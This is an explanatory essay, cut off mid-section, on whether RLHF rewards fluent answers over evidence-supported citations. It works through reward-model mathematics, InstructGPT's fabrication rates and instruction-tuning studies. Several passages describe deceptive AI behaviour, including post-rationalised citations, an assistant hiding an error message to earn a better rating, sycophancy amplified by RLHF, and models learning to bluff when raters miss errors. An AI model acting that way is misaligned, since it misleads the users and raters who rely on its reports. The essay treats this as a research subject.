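# Whether training on human feedback rewards fluent answers over grounded evidence, and what that does to citations

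## How training on human feedback works, and how a citation can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT, trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, treats it as one part of a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and training on tasks that can be checked automatically. Many chat assistants also search the web and attach citations to what they write. A citation is useful only if the cited page supports the claim, and checking that takes far longer than noticing that a paragraph reads well. People who compare answers may therefore mostly reward good writing, and models trained on their choices may improve more at looking well sourced than at citing pages that support their claims.

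DeVilling (2025) gives the strongest form of this worry in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that RLHF rewards fluency and user satisfaction but not evidence, so confident fabrication is a structural result of the training rather than a bug. The essay is a philosophical argument with no new data. Whether it is right depends on the details of the training and on the kind of citation failure in question.

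### The three stages of training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. They began with a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. In an example from Lambert, a large pretrained model was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to write about a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

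Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of that. People write good answers to sample prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them word by word.

The second stage produces a reward model. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a single number, the score. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs: six pairs from four answers, thirty-six from nine. The scores then have to predict who wins each pair. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A:

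P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Specifically, it minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

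Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes nothing. A high score therefore means only that people would pick this answer over the alternatives. Each answer also gets a single score, with no separate score for whether a particular citation supports its claim. Citation support can affect the score only by influencing which answers people choose.

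Labellers also often disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Random disagreement does little harm because it averages out over enough comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that a systematic bias becomes part of the score, however many labels a company collects. The paper is concerned with raters who work under stress, and presents this as a hypothesis still to be tested. But the same arithmetic applies to any systematic bias, including a general reluctance to open sources.

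In the third stage the model under training, called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. No person labels these answers. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so the algorithm also charges the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising

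average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. The number β sets the price of drift: a large β keeps the policy near where it began, and a small β lets it chase the reward. This problem has an exact solution. For any answer y to a given prompt,

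best new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z just makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, move the reward inside the logarithm. The goal then becomes −β times the KL divergence between the policy and this target distribution, plus β log Z, which the policy cannot change. A KL divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is the target itself. For two competing answers Z cancels out, and the new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

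Real training only approximates this optimum. Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum. An argument about what training on the pairs rewards therefore applies to it as well.

### Five properties of a cited answer

The meanings of words like "accurate", "faithful" and "grounded" overlap in this literature, so it helps to distinguish five properties. Fluency is whether the text is smooth and coherent, which a reader can judge in seconds from the answer alone. Truth is whether the claims are correct. Existence is whether the cited source is real. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search step, often produced broken links and made-up titles. Citation support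 is whether the source supports the claim attached to it. Citation faithfulness is whether the model drew the claim from that source.

An answer can have any of these without most of the others. For example, a true sentence can cite an irrelevant page, and a false sentence can be fully supported by a page that is wrong.

Faithfulness, the least familiar of the five, is whether the model actually used the document it cites. Wallat and colleagues explain it with a model that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step adds passages to the model's input before it answers. The model is asked for the capital of Germany, and the search retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, it may have used that document, or it may have answered from what it learned in pretraining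 and then attached a document that matched, which is called post-rationalisation. The post-rationalisation would be visible if the model had cited the nightlife document, because that document does not support the claim.

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Causal effect differs from support, since a model can use a page and still misreport it.

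In the Berlin case, the faithful answer and the post-rationalised one are identical text. A rater who compares finished answers can't tell them apart, and a reward model that takes only the text as input must give them the same score. Detecting the difference requires an intervention, such as planting text in a document and checking what the model then cites. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

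Citation support is easier to measure. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced the standard measures, citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

| Statement | Citations attached | What the cited pages contain |
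|---|---|---|
| The Marrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. | Harbour board history | The opening date |
| Its builders used granite and spent £9,000. | Quarry ledger; council accounts | The granite is in the ledger, the cost is in the accounts |
| Sailors could see the lamp from twenty miles away. | Tourist page | Visiting hours only |
| The last keeper left in 1968. | None | Not applicable |

The first two statements have full support, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. There are four citations. The harbour history counts towards precision and the tourist page does not. The ledger and the accounts each support only half of their sentence, but together they cover it, and Liu and colleagues count partial citations in that situation. Precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. (Those happen to be close to the averages they found when people audited four commercial search engines in early 2023: 51.5% recall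 and 74.5% precision.)

The rule for partial support can lower precision even when the reader gets more evidence. If the granite sentence gains a fifth citation, to a book that contains both facts, the book supports the whole sentence by itself. The ledger and the accounts then stop counting, and precision drops to 2 out of 5. Neither measure checks whether a claim is true, so the last keeper may well have left in 1968, regardless of the scores.

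The same audit asked people to rate fluency and usefulness separately from the citations. Engines whose answers were rated more useful tended to have less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. The sample was only four engines, and Liu and colleagues suspect the pattern arose because some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less to the point. Still, the result shows that usefulness ratings can't replace checking whether the citations support the answer.

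### The hypothesis as four links

The claim that human feedback damages citations is really a chain of four claims.

1. When evidence is costly to check, raters favour the more fluent answer.
2. Reward models learn that preference.
3. Optimisation against the reward model amplifies it.
4. The model's citations get worse as a result.

Each of these steps can happen without the next. Raters might prefer fluent answers to grounded ones, but a company's instructions might keep that bias out of the data. A reward model might learn the bias, but the policy might produce no unsupported answers for training to reinforce. Or a policy might become more fluent without its citations getting worse.

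Decent evidence supports a version of the first link. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of model outputs and a different group mark specific errors in the same outputs. They then fitted a regression to see which errors lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and contradictions of the supplied text lowered it much less. They suggest that raters rely on features they can see at once and neglect those that take work to verify. The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides without citations, so extending the finding to citations is an inference.

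*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what a system did and judge it on their best guess about the rest. One of its examples is ChatGPT's browsing, where the model has the web pages as input but the user who clicks thumbs-up has only the answer. Standard RLHF then favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater, which may not be the one that performs best. The paper proves that when such a policy falls short of the true optimum, it must make its results look better than they are, do the task less well because it spends effort on impressing the rater, or both. In a toy example, an assistant fails to install some software and earns a better rating by hiding the error message. An unsupported claim followed by a tidy citation would likewise make an answer look better than it is. The proof assumes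 raters who are otherwise quite rational, so it does not depend on their being lazy or careless.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two answers to one question compete. Answer A is polished and contains one claim that its citation does not support. Answer B is plainer, and its sources bear out everything in it. A rater notices the flaw in A with probability d. Of the raters who notice, 90% choose B. Of those who miss it, only 20% choose B, because A reads better. B's share of the votes is then

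0.9 × d + 0.2 × (1 − d) = 0.2 + 0.7d

which reaches one half at d = 3/7, or about 0.43. Whenever raters notice the flaw less often than that, training favours A. Nobody in the example needs to like unsupported claims. Nine in ten of the raters who see the problem vote against it, and A can win anyway.

If d is 0.2, B wins 34% of the votes and A wins 66%. A reward model that fits these votes exactly scores A higher than B by log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. Under the formula for the best policy, A's share of the output is 66% at β = 1, the same as its share of the votes, but about 79% at β = 0.5 and above 99% at β = 0.1. Lowering β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, therefore turns a moderate preference among raters into near-uniform behaviour.

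Collecting more votes does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 34%. Taking the majority verdict of three independent raters makes things worse, because B then wins only 27% of the time. The outcome also depends on how often the SFT model already writes answers like A. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises that to under 4% at β = 0.5, but to about 88% at β = 0.1.

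The amplification applies to good and bad answers alike. At d = 0.6, B wins 62% of the votes, and training with β = 0.1 raises its share of the model's answers above 99%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general form of this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. (The paper uses β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.) Under light optimisation, a fault becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it, and less common if they score lower.

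They also tested the prediction by using public reward models to score agreeing and correcting replies to prompts that contained a user's error. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Selecting from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it where correction scored higher. Sycophancy is a different fault from a bad citation, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the type of fault.

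Their analysis also shows that, with many pairs of answers, the reward gap follows the average log odds of the votes, not the number of pairs won. If raters prefer the flawed answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 999 times in 1,000 in the tenth, the flawed answers win nine pairs and still end up with the lower average score. A fabricated source that almost every rater spots could therefore outweigh many small failures of support that raters miss.

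### What would break the argument

The threshold of 0.43 depends on the invented percentages. If polish sways raters less, so that 40% of those who miss the flaw still choose B, the threshold falls to 0.2. If those raters split evenly, A does not win at any value of d. If raters who see the flaw tend to forgive it, and only 70% of them choose B, the threshold rises to 0.6.

Having raters check citations is the most direct solution, so the size of d matters a great deal. Ordinary users seem to check rarely. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted each reply. Of the 1,976 replies with citations, people moved the mouse to a citation in 193, just under 10%. Adding citations raised trust even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions, though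 random links earned less trust than relevant ones. A d of 0.1 would give B 27% of the votes and A a lead of about 1. But these users had no particular reason to check, and a company can pay its raters to do so.

Raters notice more errors when they are asked directly about support. *GenAudit* (2024) presents a tool that marks factual errors in summaries and shows the evidence. People who were asked only to find mistakes, and who had the source article next to the summary, found 62.2% of them without the tool and more with it. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), the majority of three raters caught 60% of the issues in answers unaided, and 77% when an AI assistant pointed out possible problems. If raters comparing two answers noticed errors at similar rates, B would be comfortably ahead. But the people in these studies were doing little besides looking for faults,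 and *GenAudit*'s testers had also done best in a selection round. A rater who has to weigh tone, completeness and length at the same time would probably notice less.

A company's instructions to its raters can also influence their votes, sometimes too much. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. They suspected this was because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility and the reward model had learned that preference. This is hard to reconcile with DeVilling's account, in which raters reliably punish uncertainty.

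The remaining option is to add an automatic source check to the reward. If the check takes 1 point off answer A for its unsupported claim, A's lead of 0.66 becomes a deficit of 0.34, and at β = 0.1 the policy writes B about 97% of the time. The smallest deduction that stops the amplification is exactly 0.66, which returns the two answers to their starting shares. Shapira and colleagues derive the equivalent penalty for sycophancy, but they warn that any practical detector makes systematic errors that the policy can learn to exploit. A check on citation support also wouldn't solve the Berlin problem, because a post-rationalised citation to the right page would pass.

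## InstructGPT and made-up content

Ouyang and colleagues measured made-up content at each stage of InstructGPT's training, so their study is a useful early test of the hypothesis. InstructGPT had no search tool and gave no citations. But many of its tasks included a text in the prompt, such as a news article to summarise, and labellers tested grounding by marking whether an answer contained anything that the text did not. An invented detail in a summary resembles an unsupported statement in a cited answer, but these tasks don't test whether a model would pick the right page to cite.

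### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers graded applicants on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers by quality and writing careful replies to delicate prompts. No part of the screening specifically tested fact-checking. To save money, OpenAI had a single labeller judge most comparisons, so nobody else was likely to catch an error that the labeller missed.

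While labellers were producing the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Using that order in training would have raised hard questions, such as when the model should refuse a request, and they left those for later work.

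The evaluation guidelines define truthfulness partly as using only information from the source in tasks like summarisation. They also let a labeller choose a slightly less truthful answer over another if it is much more helpful and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

The reward model learned from labellers whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness first, which makes it harder to draw lessons about unsupported claims. The source was in the prompt, so checking an answer took less work than opening several web pages. If training on the comparisons did encourage made-up details, the labellers may have missed them, or they may have noticed them and put helpfulness first as instructed. The study can't separate these explanations.

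### The headline result

Ouyang and colleagues call a task "closed-domain" if the answer should contain only information from the input. They report that on these tasks GPT-3, the pretrained model they started from, made something up in 41% of its answers, compared with 21% for InstructGPT.

Part of this fall comes from the model learning to do the task at all. The test prompts came from people who were writing for earlier InstructGPT models, and the researchers thought this put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. One of their published samples asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 instead continued the recipe with an invented line about baking the dish at 350° for 20–25 minutes, though the recipe gives no temperature or time.

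InstructGPT began with the same baking line, but then it wrote an actual shopping list. The list included eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, and the recipe specifies none of those quantities. The labeller's own answer, written as a demonstration for SFT, named nine ingredients and no quantities. A shopper might well prefer InstructGPT's list, and a rater who puts helpfulness first might too. (This is one of five samples that the researchers chose from fifteen, so it illustrates how a preference for helpfulness could reward invention, without showing how often that happens.)

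### What each stage contributed

In their text, Ouyang and colleagues compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, but their chart of made-up content also has a bar for the supervised model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement from January 2022, gives the numbers:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
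| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

SFT coincided with a fall of 33.6 percentage points in made-up content and RLHF with a rise of 9.4, for a net fall of 24.2. Writers can correctly say that RLHF halved fabrication if they compare the finished model with GPT-3 and use "RLHF" for the whole process, including demonstrations. They can also say it doubled fabrication if they compare the finished model with the supervised one. The second comparison matters more for the hypothesis, because people's choices between answers enter the training only after SFT.

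The announcement's 17.2% is lower than the paper's 21%. The researchers trained two versions with reinforcement learning, one of which was also trained on ordinary pretraining text during that stage, so the two figures may describe different versions. Both figures are more than twice the supervised model's rate.

Labellers nevertheless preferred the finished models' answers to the supervised models' answers overall, even when instructed to put truthfulness first. This would be expected if human feedback rewards fluent answers over grounded ones, but only 11.8% of the test prompts were closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information given in the prompt. The preference could come entirely from the other prompts, many of which asked for stories or ideas and so called for invention.

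The 9.4-point rise may also overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised model in the comparison was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning started from a different model, trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. If that starting model already made things up more than 7.8% of the time, reinforcement learning caused less of the rise, and possibly none of it.

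Answer length is another possible explanation. Labellers marked whether each answer contained any made-up content, so a longer answer had more chances to be marked as containing some. Half of the demonstrations written for labellers' own prompts had 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, and half of those for customers' prompts had 39 or fewer. A model that imitates them will tend to be brief. In a separate test of toxicity, the researchers suspected that the supervised model was giving very short or degenerate replies.

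A rough calculation shows that length alone could explain the gap between 7.8% and 17.2%. Suppose each sentence has the same small chance of containing something made up, independently of the others. If 7.8% of two-sentence answers contain something made up, the chance per sentence is about 4%. Answers 2.3 times as long would then reach 17.2%, even if the model followed its source just as closely in every sentence. Readers would still see more invented details per answer, but the obvious remedy would be shorter answers.

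The stages also used different prompts. Labellers wrote almost 90% of the demonstration prompts, and about 27% of the demonstration prompts were closed-domain. About 19% of the reward model's training prompts were closed-domain, and the reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts. The supervised model may have done better partly because a larger share of its training required it to stick to a given text.

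Ouyang and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between the supervised and final models, but chance is probably a smaller concern than the differences in training. A rise from 7.8% to 17.2% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with roughly a hundred independent answers from each model, and 11.8% of the 3,196 test prompts is about 380. The larger problem is that the rates combine models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, which can hide differences between them. The rise is probably real, but the evidence that human preferences caused it is much weaker.

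### The opposite order on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of 817 short questions that tend to attract popular falsehoods, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" The questions come with no source text, so the model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining. In OpenAI's table, the supervised model scored slightly below GPT-3, while the final model scored about twice as high as either.

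The paper's automatic scores for the largest models count true answers and, separately, answers that are both true and informative, since a model can avoid every falsehood by never giving a definite answer. In one version of the test, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

| 175-billion-parameter model | True | True and informative | True, when told to decline if unsure | True and informative, when told to decline if unsure |
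|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Nearly half of the supervised model's true answers were uninformative under the ordinary prompt. When the prompt encouraged it to decline, it avoided most falsehoods but gave little information. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone gave fewer false answers and far more useful ones, which suggests that it was better at choosing when to decline. The version with pretraining text mixed in, which OpenAI usually means by InstructGPT, lost much of this advantage and gave more false answers than the supervised model.

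These automatic scores probably overstate the gains from reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing this out. Human graders found small but statistically significant improvements over GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Human feedback can make a model better at rejecting myths and worse at sticking to a document. A labeller who marks down a false claim about heart attacks may not object to an extra pound of beef in a shopping list. The closed-domain result is the closer comparison for citations.

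### Schulman's argument for reinforcement learning

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the InstructGPT researchers, argued in an April 2023 talk that training models by imitation teaches them to make things up, and that reinforcement learning is part of the solution. His argument starts with the facts a model already learned in pretraining, according to a summary by the news site The Decoder.

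Suppose the demonstrations include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*. The model has already learned that it is science fiction, so training on that answer teaches it to produce facts it has. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the labeller correctly writes *Solo*. If the model never learned this, the training pushes it to produce a specific title without any basis for one. After enough examples like this, it may learn to answer whether or not it has the relevant fact, and so make things up even though every demonstration was true.

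Labellers cannot easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts a particular model has learned. Training a model on another model's answers has the same drawback. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to imitate its confidence without having its knowledge, and would therefore make up more.

Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model produces, so a bad guess can earn a low score. Schulman thought that, at least on simple questions, models have some usable internal estimate of whether they know the answer. Demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so.

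That depends on the reward. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spells out Schulman's argument and suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for declining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. To take invented numbers, let a correct answer earn 1, declining earn 0 and a wrong answer cost 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

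p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p exceeds 75%. Training would therefore favour declining whenever the model is less sure than that. If wrong answers cost nothing, it would always favour a guess.

Human raters weaken the penalty whenever they miss an error. Suppose they notice a wrong answer with probability d, and a wrong answer they miss earns 1, as if it were correct. A wrong answer then earns 1 − 4d on average. If raters catch half of the errors, the confidence above which answering earns more than declining falls from 75% to 50%. If they catch a quarter or fewer, declining never earns more than guessing. So the same algorithm can teach a model to admit ignorance or to bluff, depending on how many errors the raters catch.

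Schulman acknowledged much of this. According to The Decoder, he said that RLHF relies on human approval, on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers may lack the information to verify a claim. He also said that rewards based on rankings give little indication of how much more correct one answer is than another. OpenAI had already said when it announced ChatGPT that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to draw on, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. In a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

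His argument is a good reason to expect trouble from imitation and to want a reward that penalises false claims. It therefore supports RLHF only if ordinary comparisons by human raters provide such a reward, and DeVilling worries that they don't.

Goldberg also limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. He considers supervised training very effective for tasks based on a supplied text. With that limit, the argument fits the InstructGPT results fairly well, because the supervised model made up the least when it had a text to work from, and reinforcement learning helped on TruthfulQA. The fit is still loose, because TruthfulQA is mostly about popular myths. A model that repeats a myth has learned something false, which is different from having learned nothing about the Han Solo film.

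One reader of Goldberg's post cited the InstructGPT chart as evidence against the idea that SFT causes fabrication and RLHF reduces it. Another replied that the supervised model made up less content than the RLHF model only at the largest size, and only slightly. That is hard to believe, because the supervised model's overall lead was 9.4 points. If the three sizes carried equal weight and it led at only one of them, its lead there would have to be at least 28 points.

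A more serious objection is that fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network, whereas Schulman's account treats the model's stored facts as fixed and has fine-tuning teach it only how to use them. Training on the Han Solo question might therefore simply teach the model the film's title. Goldberg accepts that a model may memorise individual answers, which would be harmless. The harm would come if it also generalised and learned to answer other questions confidently when it has no facts about them.

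Researchers have since fine-tuned models on facts that were new to them, and have mostly found that this encourages fabrication. Others have tested the case for reinforcement by using automatic fact checks to choose the preferred answers, and the resulting models wrote more accurate biographies. Those experiments support training against errors that a checker can find, but they don't show how many of those errors a human rater would catch.

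Schulman also proposed letting models retrieve and cite sources, as OpenAI had already done with WebGPT. Citations could help raters find errors, which would strengthen the penalty for guessing, but only if the raters read the cited pages.

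## Instruction tuning and the use of supplied documents

A model that retrieves pages can cite them well only if it bases its answer on them. It can also draw on its parametric knowledge, the facts it learned during pretraining and stores in its parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should favour the supplied text, since many of its examples ask for a summary of a passage or an answer drawn from one. InstructGPT's supervised model made up far less than GPT-3 on such tasks. But researchers who tested models repeatedly during SFT found that this benefit can fade as training continues. SFT involves no comparisons between answers, so any harm it does to grounding can't come from raters who prefer fluent text.

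### Reliance on the document rises, then falls

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models answer from a supplied document or from memory by giving them documents that contradict well-known facts. In one passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. If a model then names Kabul as the capital instead of Herat, it has answered from memory rather than from the document. The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about invented world events. Another task was to finish a famous quotation with the wrong word, as in "absence makes the heart grow heavy".

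They fine-tuned three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca), and ran the tests every 50 training steps. When they trained Llama 2 on TULU, its reliance on the document rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The other models and datasets produced the same rise and fall.

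Average scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it. An explicit instruction to answer only from the supplied text didn't prevent the decline.

In that run, the model lost most of an early gain during SFT, but its final 35% was still slightly above the 30% at the start. Stopping early would have kept more of the gain but left the standard scores somewhat lower.

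### Training examples that reward recall

Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to documents that repeat what the model has already learned. They compare a passage about someone called Emmy, who loved playing the violin, with the same passage about Einstein. The model needs the passage to answer which instrument Emmy played, but it may be able to answer the same question about Einstein from memory.

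Training pushes hardest on the examples that a model gets wrong. If the model gives the right word a probability of p, the push on that word's score has strength 1 − p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p starts at 0.1 for the Emmy question and 0.7 for the Einstein question. The Emmy example pushes with strength 0.9 towards using the passage. The Einstein example pushes with strength 0.3 towards memory, assuming that memory is the better guide to that answer, so the net push is towards the passage. Once the model has learned to use passages, p for the Emmy question might reach 0.95, which leaves a push of only 0.05. If the Einstein push is still about 0.3, training now moves the model back towards memory.

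Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this reversal for a single-layer network, under simplifying assumptions. They then tested the explanation on Llama 2 by changing the training data. Removing the roughly 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or their capitals did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't simply memorising facts that contradicted the test. Keeping only the 30% or so of examples that came with a document didn't stop it either. Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the document nearly eliminated the decline. The same filter worked on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

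Filtering is often impractical because many instruction datasets don't separate the document from the question, so Goyal and colleagues also tried adding passages with swapped names, equal to 10% of Alpaca. Llama 2 then answered from the altered biographies much more often, but it did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. The added passages made little difference on TULU, where they made up only 1% of the data. Another remedy was to train only the parts of the network that control which words it attends to. That helped with the world events but not with the biographies or quotations, and it could lower the standard scores.

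### How an ignored document damages a citation

Suppose someone asks who runs a company, and the search step retrieves a page about a chief executive who took over last month. A model that answers from memory names the predecessor, and then needs a source for a claim it didn't take from any retrieved page. If it cites the retrieved page, which contradicts the claim, both citation recall and citation precision fall. If it cites an older page that names the predecessor, both measures stay high but the answer is out of date. If it cites nothing, only recall falls.

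When the page and the model's memory agree, the citation passes any check on support, as in the Berlin example, so an audit may barely detect that a model ignores its documents. If pages contradict the model's memory on 4% of statements (an invented figure), and its answer follows memory instead of the page in half of those cases, only 2% of statements are wrong for this reason. Those errors would tend to involve recent events and corrected facts, which are common reasons to search.

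A model that followed every document would repeat the documents' errors. One of Goyal and colleagues' passages credits the *Iliad* to Johannes Kepler, and a useful assistant would report that claim without endorsing it. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between documents and memory do the most harm on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and that pushing a model to rely on the document makes its answers worse when its memory is the better source. A citation only has to represent the page correctly, even when the page is wrong.

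### Instruction data without documents

Goyal and colleagues trained on mixtures of tasks with and without documents. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained on the two kinds of task one after the other. They first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and summarise news articles, then trained it on about 257,000 general instructions, after removing examples that came with a text. The model's score for following instructions, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness score, an automatic measure of whether the source implies what the model wrote, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and full-sentence answers. Faithfulness fell much less on questions that the model could answer by copying a phrase.

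The second stage also made answers longer, so Wu and colleagues separately examined answers no longer than the reference answer and those that exceeded it by more than 100 tokens. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and more in the longer one, so length explains only part of the loss. The usual score for overlap with reference answers fell only slightly for these tasks, from 0.34 to 0.32.

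*Dancing in Chains* also reports the reverse experiment. Training Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, on document tasks alone lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. One simple reading of both results is that a model gets worse at whatever its latest training leaves out. If so, the results are a good reason to keep documents in the instruction data, but weaker evidence about ordinary SFT, which usually includes some.

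Mixing the two kinds of data reduced the conflict. Wu and colleagues improved on this by having the mixed model write several answers to each prompt, scoring them automatically for both faithfulness and instruction following, and training on the best ones. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over the plain mixture, and instruction-following scores stayed about as high. A higher-quality set one-third the size raised faithfulness by up to 31.3%.

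### Facts the model never learned

SFT can also affect a model's answers when no document is supplied. Schulman had argued that demonstrations containing unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They asked it short factual questions, repeating each one many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

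The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts barely reduced accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all, and they reduced accuracy substantially. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Even on questions that the pretrained model had consistently answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

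Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a regression:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy if the model learns only the known half, and 36.4% if it learns everything. This supports Schulman's argument, but only in a limited form, because with a natural mix of known and unknown facts, training for 50 passes lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points compared with stopping early. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later found that learning a new answer makes a model more likely to produce that answer in unrelated contexts too, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

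### Longer answers with more errors

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured factual accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers, then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with the supervised model rather than people judging which answers were better. The researchers then asked each version for biographies of 183 people and used an automatic checker to split the text into single facts and verify them.

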